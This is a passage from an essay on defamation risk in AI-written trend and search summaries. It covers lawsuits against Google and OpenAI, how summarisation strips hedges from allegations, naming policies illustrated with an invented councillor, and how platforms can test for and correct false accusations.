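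Starbuck replied that two people had approached him about false statements from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. That number is probably worthless as evidence, since chatbots can invent statistics. Adams accepted it for the moment because, at this stage, Delaware requires a claimant to show only that a claim is possible. Starbuck will need better evidence later, and his lawyer acknowledged that finding the two people might be difficult.

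A claimant suing over a trend summary would avoid most of this trouble. The platform publishes one text to many users and probably has a record of how often it displayed that text. It also cannot easily blame the user. After Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson told reporters that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", as the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reported. With a trend summary, only the platform prompts the system. People can still manipulate the summary by flooding X with false posts, but the platform accepts that risk when it decides to summarise them.

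Proving harm may also be easier. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the complaint alleges that the overview falsely said Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and that the cited sources did not support this. The company says customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court, a ruling that decided only where the case would be heard.

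Wolf River can point to particular contracts to show harm, which a shopkeeper whose customers quietly go elsewhere cannot do. Google wanted Tennessee law to apply to Starbuck's case. That law does not let courts presume harm even from a serious accusation, but Adams held that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress was enough for the case to continue under it.

### Whether posts can prove an accusation

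A less noticed point in the Munich judgment matters a great deal for trend summaries. Google defended some of its claims with negative reviews from rating websites and complaints from discussion forums, in which customers described unwanted reminders, late deliveries and poor service.

The court held that reviews by unknown users did not show that the claims were true. Rating websites do not normally check reviews before publishing them, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them either. Because the claims could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to provide evidence that they were true. It could not, so the court treated the claims as false for the purposes of the interim order.

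Some of the reviews also did not support the overview's false accusation that the publisher lured people into subscriptions without their knowledge. They were from dissatisfied customers writing about subscriptions that went wrong. A summariser could make the same mistake by turning forty posts complaining about a vet's bills into a claim that the vet commits fraud.

Under this reasoning, a platform that published an accusation based on 4,000 anonymous posts would need better evidence than the posts, such as a police statement, a court record or a witness willing to testify. The platform's position would be stronger under American law, where the claimant usually has to prove that an accusation is false. Even then, the claimant could argue that the platform was careless to publish without other evidence.

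### What counts as fault

German courts can order somebody to stop an unlawful statement even if that person was not careless, so the publishers did not have to show that Google was at fault. A claim for damages generally requires fault. Because the publishers had already complained, the court left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint. The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar overview.

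Fault is the hardest part of an American defamation case over an AI summary, because usually nobody at the company has read the text before it appears. It is particularly hard for public figures, who must prove actual malice. Suppose a platform publishes 200 harmful allegations a day and knows from its own tests that about 1% are false. The platform knows that it will falsely accuse roughly two people a day, but it doesn't know which of the allegations are false.

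Walters argued that this general knowledge was enough, because OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent things and still promoted it as a research tool. The judge disagreed because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Walters also failed to prove negligence, since he had not shown what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

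The result protects companies from liability for every mistake that a useful tool makes, but it also rewards a company whose employees never look at what its system writes about public figures. Volokh's answer is that once someone tells the company that its system is producing a specific false accusation, the company knows about it and may be liable if it does nothing to block it.

Both *Starbuck* and *Keene* will test this idea if they get that far. Starbuck complained publicly on X in 2023 and 2024 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and corresponded with a Google employee, who later wrote that she could not help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, according to the complaint. The first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation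 Suit* (2026) says the case is about Bard, but Adams's opinion shows that Starbuck is suing over the later statements.

Google objected that Starbuck had not disclosed what the letters said, and that he had sent them to lawyers, not to the people responsible for the AI. A claimant must eventually prove that the people in the organisation responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Adams did not decide who those people were. She noted that managing such a tool is a team effort, and would not rule out the legal department before seeing any evidence. She also allowed Starbuck to rely, for now, on a chatbot's supposed admission that Google had deliberately designed it to harm him. A chatbot seems a poor source for Google's motives, and Adams said the parties could investigate the supposed admission later.

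Keene alleges that he complained to Google in May and June 2025, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error. According to his amended complaint, on 15 June 2026 an overview still falsely described him as serving a life sentence. The judge treats him as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. If his account is true, Google had more than a year to deal with a false claim it had already acknowledged, which is much stronger evidence of actual malice than a general awareness that AI makes mistakes. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in October.

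A rule based on complaints works less well for trend summaries than for search engines, because a trend may be over before the person complains, whereas a search engine may give the same false answer for months. Klay Thompson would probably have struggled to prove actual malice over the first version of the false brick story, because it could have appeared without anyone at X knowing about it. He would have had a stronger case for the period after users pointed out the mistake, if he could show that somebody responsible at X had noticed.

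Replies on X may not count as notice, because the software may process a reply that calls a summary false without any employee seeing it. Adams refused to disregard Starbuck's posts, but Starbuck had tagged Google's chief executive and other staff, and an employee had answered him. A shopkeeper who replies to a trend summary to deny stealing anything might get no answer.

Private people usually need to prove only negligence, and the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked may be easier to find for a trend summary. A claimant could show that news agencies check accusations before publishing them, that Wikipedia leaves out serious claims based on posts, and that the platform could have automatically compared its summary with the posts. If the summary mentioned an arrest and the posts did not, a jury might well conclude that a careful company would have caught the error.

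## Deciding whether and how to name someone

Once the checks are done, the system has to decide what to publish. Suppose the council in the invented town of Thornmere votes 7–5 to allow 300 homes on the site of an old hospital. The next day, 4,000 posts accuse Councillor Dilys Marrick, who voted for the plan, of taking a £20,000 bribe from the developer, and her name is trending. All of these posts trace to one anonymous account, which gives no evidence, and Marrick posts a denial from her own account. Another 900 posts complain about traffic and school places.

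The system has five choices.

| Choice | Possible headline | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the topic | None | The posts contain little besides a poorly supported accusation |
| Describe the discussion without the name | "Thornmere residents argue over 300 new homes" | The posts also discuss something that makes sense without the name |
| Name the person but omit the allegation | "Councillor Dilys Marrick votes for 300 new homes" | Reliable sources confirm that the person did something newsworthy |
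| Report the allegation with its source and any denial | "Anonymous account accuses Marrick of bribery; she denies it" | Good evidence supports the allegation, or it matters that this accuser made it |
| Report that the allegation is false | "Police clear Marrick of taking a bribe" | Good evidence contradicts an allegation that many readers have already seen |

Omitting the topic protects the person named only if the platform also removes the name from the trending list. Otherwise people tap "Dilys Marrick" to find out what happened and see thousands of accusations. Residents who wanted to read about the new homes also lose a useful summary.

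Leaving out only the name often fails because readers can work it out, so it is safer to leave out the allegation too. "Thornmere councillor faces bribery claims" casts suspicion on all seven councillors who voted for the plan, and the posts below the summary identify Marrick anyway. A platform can test a draft by giving it to a second model, along with the linked posts and a search engine, and asking whom the allegation concerns. If the model can identify Marrick, readers can too.

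Naming Marrick without the allegation can still convey it, as Sally Bercow's tweet about Lord McAlpine did, because people who know the rumour will connect it to her. It can also mislead people who don't know the rumour. "Marrick is trending after voting for new homes" would be untrue, since she is trending because of the bribery posts. The system could report her vote without presenting it as the reason for the trend, but few readers need to know how one councillor voted.

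Careful wording can't make up for missing evidence. Even if a summary accurately reports the allegation, its anonymous source and the denial, it still tells a large audience that an unknown person has accused Marrick of a crime. Putting her denial next to the accusation also makes the two look equally well supported, when the accuser has offered nothing for her to rebut.

Calling the allegation false requires evidence too. The tracing shows only that nobody has backed it with evidence. If Marrick later turned out to be guilty, the platform would have vouched for her and wrongly accused the account's owner of spreading a falsehood.

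Even a correct debunking can do harm if few people have heard the claim. Suppose 50,000 people have seen the posts and a fifth of them believe the accusation. A summary calling it false reaches a million people, including all 50,000, and persuades 80% of the believers, so it corrects 8,000 people. But if 2% of the 950,000 new readers remember only "Marrick" and "bribe", the summary also creates 19,000 new believers. If 600,000 of the million had already seen the posts, the same rates would give 96,000 corrections and 8,000 new believers. These rates are invented, but a platform can measure how far a claim has spread before deciding whether to debunk it.

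### How shortening removes the doubt

A system that decides to report an allegation can still ruin it by shortening the text.

| Text | Words | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous account alleges, without giving evidence, that Councillor Dilys Marrick took £20,000 from a developer. Marrick denies it. | 19 | Nothing |
| Councillor Dilys Marrick allegedly took £20,000 from a developer, which she denies. | 12 | The speaker and the lack of evidence |
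| Marrick accused of taking £20,000 from developer | 7 | The denial |
| Marrick's £20,000 developer bribe | 4 | Any sign that this is an allegation |

Each version is still grammatical and on topic, which makes "allegedly", the speaker and the denial easy to cut. "Accused of" is particularly tempting in a headline because it lets the writer mention an accusation without saying who made it.

The most detailed recent measurements of this loss come from medicine. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 phrases that indicate how certain a finding is, such as "possible pneumonia". Three models summarised the documents for other clinicians. The models preserved the original level of certainty for only 43% to 46% of the findings they kept. They turned 38% to 42% into flat statements, as if "possible pneumonia" had become "pneumonia", and made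 only about 2% less certain.

These figures cover more than hedges, because about a third of the phrases rule something out, as in "no evidence of pneumonia". The phrases were selected by software, which reviewers found accurate 82% of the time when they checked a sample. But the errors were heavily one-sided, and their direction is what matters for an accused person.

Telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share of findings they summarised with the right level of certainty to 56–63%. But they also included more findings, so the improvement is smaller when measured against the original documents. Multiplying the study's rates shows that flat statements fell from 19–23% of all the original phrases to 15–17%. Rewriting for patients, who are general readers like those of a trend summary, was riskier than summarising for clinicians. Without the extra instruction, the models kept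 the right level of certainty in only 34–39% of cases when rewriting for patients.

X users usually hedge informally, with phrases such as "not sure but" or "my mate reckons", and summaries may be especially likely to drop these. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty increased, but by less than the conversational ones fell. Formal writing may be losing hedges too. *SciZoom* (2026) found 22.8% fewer hedging words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, although this doesn't prove that the models removed them.

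A separate check after summarising may catch changes in certainty that the model introduced while writing. In the medical study, Gemini 2.5 Flash preserved the level of certainty in only 46% of the findings it kept when summarising, but it identified the level correctly 78% of the time when Du and colleagues asked about one short passage at a time. The three models tested were not the best available even in mid-2026, so newer ones may do better at both tasks.

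*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers suitable questions for that check, such as whether the summary omits words like "may" or "appears to", and how well it attributes each claim to the person who made it without "generalizing to broader consensus". The system should check the headline, summary and hook separately, because a reader may see only one of them. If a headline has no room for an allegation's source and status, the system should cut the allegation.

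### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries show how much damage shortening alone can do. Some of the text they shortened came from brief news alerts that journalists had already checked, so the software didn't need to judge any rumours. It still produced false headlines about named people, the best known of which said that a murder suspect had shot himself.

In November 2024, according to the BBC, the software summarised a New York Times report of an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as "Netanyahu arrested", which was false. The BBC could not independently verify a screenshot of the headline. A trend summary might similarly overstate how far a case has gone by reporting a charge as a conviction.

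In January 2025, an alert announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had only won his semi-final. Within hours, another falsely told some BBC Sport users that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traced this to a story about a gay Brazilian player. The alert called Nadal, who is Spanish, a "Brazilian tennis player", so a simple check of his nationality could have caught the mistake. Fowler (2025), a Washington Post columnist, received a summary that falsely announced the firing of Pete Hegseth and the confirmation of two cabinet nominees, Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio.

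When Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, it italicized the remaining ones, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The same update included a clearer notice about unexpected results and let users control an app's summaries from the lock screen, Fowler wrote.

Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that users could turn them on or off for each category of app, and that Apple had added italics, an AI label and a way to report problems. The setup screen warned in red that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. iOS 27 still offers notification summaries and lets users choose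 which notifications to include, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

These changes help readers and news organisations, whose names had appeared beside headlines they never wrote. They do much less for the people in the headlines, since Nadal can turn off summaries on his own phone but not on anyone else's. Apple also said it had improved the summaries themselves, but did not announce an error rate.

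Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends press freedom, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard no newspaper could meet either. A more practical rule would be to show the original headline unchanged whenever it connects a named person with a crime. Apple already has that headline, so the rule would need only a little more space on the screen.

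### What AI developers' rules require

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, treats sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an error in carrying out a task. Its suggestions for limiting the harm include avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

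That advice suits a conversation where the user can ask another question. It helps Marrick less, because he isn't the user and would suffer even if the model expressed its uncertainty perfectly. An update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This is relevant if a platform's software prompts a model to "explain why people are angry about Marrick's bribe", because the model should question whether there was a bribe before it explains the anger.

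Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on detailed rules. It asks Claude to avoid expressing more confidence than it has and to work as a conscientious professional would. For example, when Claude helps a journalist, it should source and fact-check as an exemplary journalist would. The constitution also says that excessive caution has real downsides. In the Thornmere case, the journalistic standard would rule out treating 4,000 copies as confirmation, but the platform would still have to give Claude a way to check the claim.

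xAI has published prompts for Grok since May 2025. A version from that summer told the chatbot to seek diverse sources representing all parties when analysing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Following it might bring in Marrick's denial, but it sets no minimum evidence for repeating a crime allegation. Instructions for the chatbot also don't reveal what X tells the software that writes Stories.

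Prompts are also easy to change. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* reports that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures to prevent such changes.

A model may not follow a published rule. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

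A platform that writes its own naming policy may have the same difficulty. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read a conversation and a policy, averaging about 20 rules, and list every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 systems tested, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used unfamiliar invented concepts.

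The scoring was strict, since one missed rule made the whole answer wrong, and later models may do better. But a naming policy is full of exceptions, such as "leave out the allegation unless prosecutors have filed charges, and even then leave out the victim". It would be safer to have the model answer a few narrow questions and let ordinary software apply the policy. The software would block any draft containing a crime allegation that no approved source supports, whatever reasons the model gave for publishing it.

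### Writing the councillor's summary

A bad summary of the Thornmere posts might read as follows.

> **Marrick Bribery Scandal Rocks Thornmere**
>
> Councillor Dilys Marrick took £20,000 from a developer before approving 300 homes, according to multiple reports. Residents are demanding answers as pressure on her grows. Marrick has denied wrongdoing.

The headline treats the bribe as a fact, and a notification might show nothing else. The "multiple reports" are copies of one post. Six other councillors also voted for the homes, so Marrick didn't approve them alone. The claim of growing pressure is a guess based on the number of reposts. Her denial comes last, where a reader or another piece of software is most likely to cut it. "Denied wrongdoing" is also vaguer than her statement that she took no bribe.

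An editor could fix all this by writing, "One anonymous account has accused Councillor Dilys Marrick of taking a bribe, without giving evidence. She denies it." The system still shouldn't publish that, because it would give an unsupported accusation a much larger audience. The summary should be about the homes instead.

> **Thornmere approves 300 homes on old hospital site**
>
> Thornmere council voted 7–5 to allow 300 homes on the site of the old hospital. Some residents posting about the plan are worried about traffic and school places.

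The result of the vote comes from the council's records, and the residents' worries from the 900 other posts. The platform should link to some of those posts and label the trend "Thornmere housing plan". The summary is less informative because it leaves out why Marrick is trending. Adding "some posts make unverified claims about a councillor" would send readers who want to know why looking for the accusation, so it is better to explain the policy on a help page.

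The system should also pass the accusation to a human reviewer, because a bribe over 300 homes would matter a great deal to the town. The reviewer could ask the account's owner for documents and Marrick for a response.

Now suppose prosecutors charge Marrick with bribery and nothing else changes.

> **Prosecutors charge Thornmere councillor with bribery**
>
> Prosecutors have charged Councillor Dilys Marrick with taking a bribe from the developer of 300 homes on the town's old hospital site. When the accusation appeared online, Marrick denied taking a bribe. No court has ruled on the charge.

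The allegation now has an official source, and residents have good reason to know that one of their councillors faces a criminal charge related to her work. The summary would be the same with 40 posts as with 4,000. The system must first read the prosecutors' announcement and confirm that it concerns this Dilys Marrick. It should leave out the £20,000 unless the charge includes that figure, because otherwise the summary would mix an official charge with a claim from an anonymous post.

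Marrick made her denial before she was charged, so "Marrick denies the charge" would be invented until she responds to it. The fair report privilege may protect an accurate account of the charge. In England, however, posts declaring her guilty could prejudice a trial and so risk contempt of court, so the platform should not display them under the summary. The system should follow the case and report its outcome as prominently as the charge.

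A complaint to the police would not justify the same change, because the anonymous account's owner could file one and post "police are looking into Marrick" the same day. Even if the post were true, the evidence against her would be no stronger.

### Whether caution protects the powerful

This approach could help a corrupt councillor. If Marrick did take the money, the anonymous account might belong to a council clerk who saw the payment and is afraid of losing a job. Charges could take years, or might never come if the local police are friendly with the council or a national government controls the prosecutors. Marrick can deny the claim at any time, and people believe officials partly because of their position. A summariser that waits for official confirmation would repeat the pattern of institutions ignoring people without status who are telling the truth.

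I think this is a good argument against accepting only official sources, but a much weaker one for publishing unsupported accusations. With the illustrative figures from the shopkeeper example, an accusation made by one person has about a 5% chance of being true. Publishing 100 such accusations would expose about five guilty people and falsely accuse about 95 others. Bribery by councillors might be more common, but even if 30 of the 100 accusations were true, publishing them would harm 70 innocent people.

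Leaving an accusation out of a summary also doesn't delete the clerk's post. Other users can still read it, and a reporter can contact the clerk. But many people will read only the summary, so a true accusation may fade before anyone investigates it. A platform should admit this drawback rather than pretend its summary is neutral.

The platform can reduce the downside by judging the evidence instead of the accuser's rank. If the clerk posts a record of the payment, the bank details match the developer's published accounts, and a second employee independently describes the same meeting, a human reviewer could approve a report that includes Marrick's response, even before any charges are filed. The platform should put more effort into checking an accusation about an elected official's work than one about a shopkeeper's private life, because voters can act on the answer.

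A lower standard would also help powerful people. A developer who had lost the vote could pay for 4,000 posts accusing a councillor who opposed the homes, and the clerk could not afford to do the same. Storm-1516's apparent role in the false accusations against Sherrod Brown suggests that states will use the same method.

It would be more worrying if a platform demanded documents before reporting accusations against its owner's allies but accepted rumours about the owner's opponents. Outsiders could look for this bias if the platform published the numbers of allegations it withheld and reported, broken down by the accused person's party and type of office, without names.

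## Testing the system and correcting its errors

A platform has to test its system on cases where it already knows the right answer to find out how many allegations the system should have withheld. The published count of withheld allegations doesn't show this.

### Building a test set

Each test case should contain the posts as they stood at a particular hour, the pages they linked to and the result the system should produce. The test set needs several kinds of case, because a system that recognises jokes may still confuse two people with the same name.

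| Kind of case | Example | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke or slang | Fans write that a village goalkeeper "robbed" the visitors with a late save | Describe the save | Report a robbery |
| Same name | Posts about a vet, mixed with a court report about an accountant of the same name | Leave out the conviction | Call the vet a fraudster |
| Copied rumour | 4,000 posts repeat one anonymous claim that a councillor took a bribe | Leave out the bribe | Cite "multiple reports" of a bribe |
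| Planted story | A forged newscast quotes four invented accusers | Leave it out, or call it false | Report four accusers |
| True accusation | Two nurses separately describe a surgeon's mistakes, and a hospital document confirms them | Send it to a reviewer, or report it with the surgeon's response | Withhold it as a rumour |
| Formal charge | Prosecutors charge a councillor with bribery | Report the charge as a charge | Withhold it, or report a conviction |

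Without the true accusations and the formal charges, a system that never mentioned anybody would get a perfect score.

Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful for testing. The bribery rumour and the bribery charge can use the same 4,000 posts, with the prosecutors' announcement added only in the second case. A system that withholds the rumour and reports the charge is responding to the evidence. Cutting the 4,000 posts to 40, or changing the councillor's party, should not change either result.

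Famous errors make poor test cases. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers have found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers about a false claim once the articles enter its training data. A new model may therefore recognise the joke about Klay Thompson's bricks only because its training data included news coverage of Grok's mistake, which is weak evidence that it will handle a new joke correctly. The platform should keep writing new test cases and hide them from the engineers who tune the system.

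The test also needs reliable answers. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's public verdicts on X posts with those of professional fact-checkers. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check? True!*). If one fact-checker supplied all the answers, the test would penalise a system for reasonable disagreements. Court records and published corrections are safer sources, and so are invented cases, because whoever writes them decides what happened.

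### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a platform drafts 200 summaries a day that contain harmful allegations. Most are based on police statements and court reports, so only 5% are false. A final check stops 90% of the false summaries and 8% of the true ones.

| | Published | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False allegations | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| True allegations | About 175 | About 15 | 190 |

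The platform still publishes a false accusation every day, or about 365 a year, and it withholds about 15 true reports a day.

A single accuracy score would hide the check's benefit. The check makes the right decision about 184 of the 200 summaries, or 92%. Without the check, the platform would publish all 200, and 190 of those decisions would be correct, or 95%. By that measure the check makes the system worse, although it prevents nine false accusations a day.

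A stricter check might stop 99% of the false allegations and 30% of the true ones. The platform would publish a false accusation about once every ten days, but it would withhold 57 true reports a day instead of 15. For each extra false accusation it prevented, it would withhold about 46 more true reports. Human reviewers can reduce that number by checking the summaries that were stopped. About four people could review the roughly 67 stopped each day, while reviewing all 200 would take 13.

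The results also depend on how many of the allegations are false. If many forged stories spread on the platform before an election and 30% of the 200 allegations are false, the original check lets through six false accusations a day instead of one. The check still misses the same share of false allegations, so testing it alone would not reveal the increase. The platform has to keep sampling live summaries and investigating whether they are true.

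Withholding every claim that users question would catch more falsehoods but would probably also remove many true claims, because a question under a post seems to be weak evidence that the post is false. Wack and Warren studied posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok can be wrong, but in a sample of its verdicts that a second AI system could assess, that system agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. Many of these posts were probably not about named people, so the share of true posts may differ for accusations.

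Errors also differ in how many people see them. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a research review, suggests "exposure-weighted accuracy" as one measure, which would give more weight to errors that more people saw. This is sensible for a false claim about an election, but it works badly for one about a village shopkeeper, who may lose more from 500 readers in the village than from a million elsewhere. The platform should therefore also report the unweighted number of people falsely accused.

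### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the system writes 300 test summaries, in the same mix as its live ones, and publishes no false allegation. That sounds safe, but a system that publishes one in 1% of its summaries has a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of passing the same test. About one such system in 20 would get through without an error. By the usual statistical standard, which tolerates a 5% chance of being misled, the test can't rule out an error rate of just under 1%. On 200 summaries a day, that is about two false accusations daily.

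It takes about 3,000 tests without an error to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, which would mean one false accusation every five days. Splitting the tests by type of case makes each result less certain. If the 300 tests cover six types equally, each type gets 50, and 50 tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

Testing is more efficient when it concentrates on dangerous cases. If all 300 tests contain false allegations and the system stops every one, it probably misses fewer than 1% of false allegations. If it received ten false allegations a day, it would then publish at most about one every ten days. Measuring how often the system withholds true reports requires separate test cases.

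This arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred rewordings of the brick joke are closer to one test than to 300, much as copied posts are one source. A language model can also write different summaries of the same posts, so the platform should run each case several times and count it as a failure if any summary contains the false allegation.

### Outside audits of chatbots and search summaries

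Outsiders have tested chatbots much more than trend summaries. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 without knowing which assistant had written each one. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, which is a good rule for testing trend summaries too.

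The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, for example when a linked page did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news, an error similar to the one about Klay Thompson. ChatGPT wrongly reported that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the convicted man. The BBC article it cited said the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer considered the error unfair to the police because it made them look slower than they were.

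The assistants in the study are well behind those of late 2026, and they were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But their project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem.

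For a trend summary, the bigger limitation is the choice of questions. The organisers had to choose them well in advance, so few were about developing stories, which the assistants handled badly. Even leaving sourcing aside, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem. The study also excluded Google's AI Overviews because they often did not appear for current news. It did not count false accusations against individuals, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how often a trend summary would make one.

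NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is closer to a test of planted stories. It tests 11 chatbots on ten provably false claims from the news. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots in the January edition repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The latest edition, from May 2026, is free only to people who fill in a form, and its public page gives no overall rate.

NewsGuard's earlier tests show why repeating falsehoods and declining to answer need separate scores. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), leading AI tools repeated false information 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But the EBU quotes another NewsGuard finding, that the tools declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. If the remaining answers were correct, the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65% while the share of false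 ones nearly doubled.

*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a NewsGuard audit, measured how often 11 AI tools repeated false claims or declined to answer. Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense when someone wants an answer, but much less sense for a trend summary, where silence about a false accusation is a success. The test also contains no true claims, so a chatbot that called every claim false would pass.

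In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search summaries on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked two questions about each story. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The search summaries did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, DuckDuckGo's debunked fewer, and Bing's debunked the fewest, failing on most of them.

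The summaries also left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search links did. NPR counted the links as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. A shorter text, such as a one-paragraph trend summary, may leave that context out. Meta AI's answer to one question, for example, first treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a magazine's reporting and did not express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

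Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, which found that they could become less accurate when prompts were imperfect. A platform should therefore test its summariser with the exact instructions it uses in production, including any that ask why a person is trending.

Indicator's dashboard of Grok fact-check requests shows which post drew the most requests each day, along with Grok's typical reply and any Community Notes. Indicator considers a large number of requests a good sign that a post contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The dashboard does not establish which, and Indicator warns readers that Grok's ratings may be wrong. A platform could use a similar count to decide which summaries a person should review first. This count would miss most accusations against private people, since a false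 story about a bus driver, for example, is unlikely to be the most questioned post of the day.

### Withdrawing a false claim

Even a good system will make errors, so the platform needs a procedure for correcting them before it publishes its first summary.

Correction should begin with a way for the person named to report a problem. The Munich publishers' first complaint went to an address that Google said could not process it. A link under every summary should open a short form that works without an account and accepts reports from a relative or a lawyer. The form should ask which sentence is wrong but not require proof, because a shopkeeper accused of theft can't prove that he has never stolen anything. The platform should also send staff any reply under a summary in which someone appears to deny an accusation against them.

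The platform should hide the summary as soon as a plausible report arrives and investigate afterwards. If 1,000 people a minute are reading it, another 60,000 will see it during an hour of checking. Hiding only the disputed sentence is not enough, because the headline, the promotional hook and the trend label may all repeat the claim. The platform should also tell customers who receive the text for their own websites to remove it.

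Next, the platform should search for other versions of the claim. "Stole from a charity" may appear elsewhere as "helped himself to donations", in another language, or in a summary that calls the shopkeeper "the owner of the corner shop". A search for the original sentence would miss these, so the system should record who the claim is about and what they are accused of, then compare each live summary with both. A person should review the matches, because a summary such as "Police clear shopkeeper of theft" would also match, even though it doesn't repeat the accusation.

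People who saw the false claim should get a notice, such as "A summary you saw on Tuesday falsely said that police had arrested a shopkeeper for theft. There was no arrest." The platform can use its display records to send the notice only to those people. In the earlier illustration, a public debunking corrected 8,000 people but led 19,000 others to believe the claim. A notice sent only to the 50,000 who had seen the claim would correct the same 8,000 people without spreading it to anyone else. The person falsely accused should have a say in the wording, and may prefer that the platform send nothing.

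The platform can't leave this job to Community Notes. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample displayed a note, although users had asked Grok to verify every one of them. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 11.2% of 69,157 posts on which users had consulted Grok received at least one request for a note. X also displays only notes that mark a post as potentially misleading, so notes can't confirm a true report that the platform wrongly withheld or that readers wrongly doubt.

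After withdrawing a summary, the platform should keep every version of it, the posts behind it, the model and instructions that produced it, the number of people who saw it and the time of each complaint. Engineers need this record to find the cause of the error, and the shopkeeper may need it to explain to a bank or a landlord what happened. Because the record contains a false accusation, only a few staff should have access, and the person accused should be able to get a copy.

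### Why a false claim comes back

A correction to an online newspaper article normally lasts, but a false claim deleted from a trend summary may return because the software keeps rewriting the summary and the posts that produced the claim are still there. Users may also have quoted the withdrawn summary in new posts, which gives the software more copies of the claim to process. The claim may also be in the model's training data.

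A small chance of repeating the error adds up quickly. Suppose each new version has a 0.5% chance of bringing the claim back and the system rewrites the summary every ten minutes. The chance that at least one of the day's 144 versions contains the claim is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁴, or about 51%. An engineer who checked the next ten versions would probably find nothing wrong.

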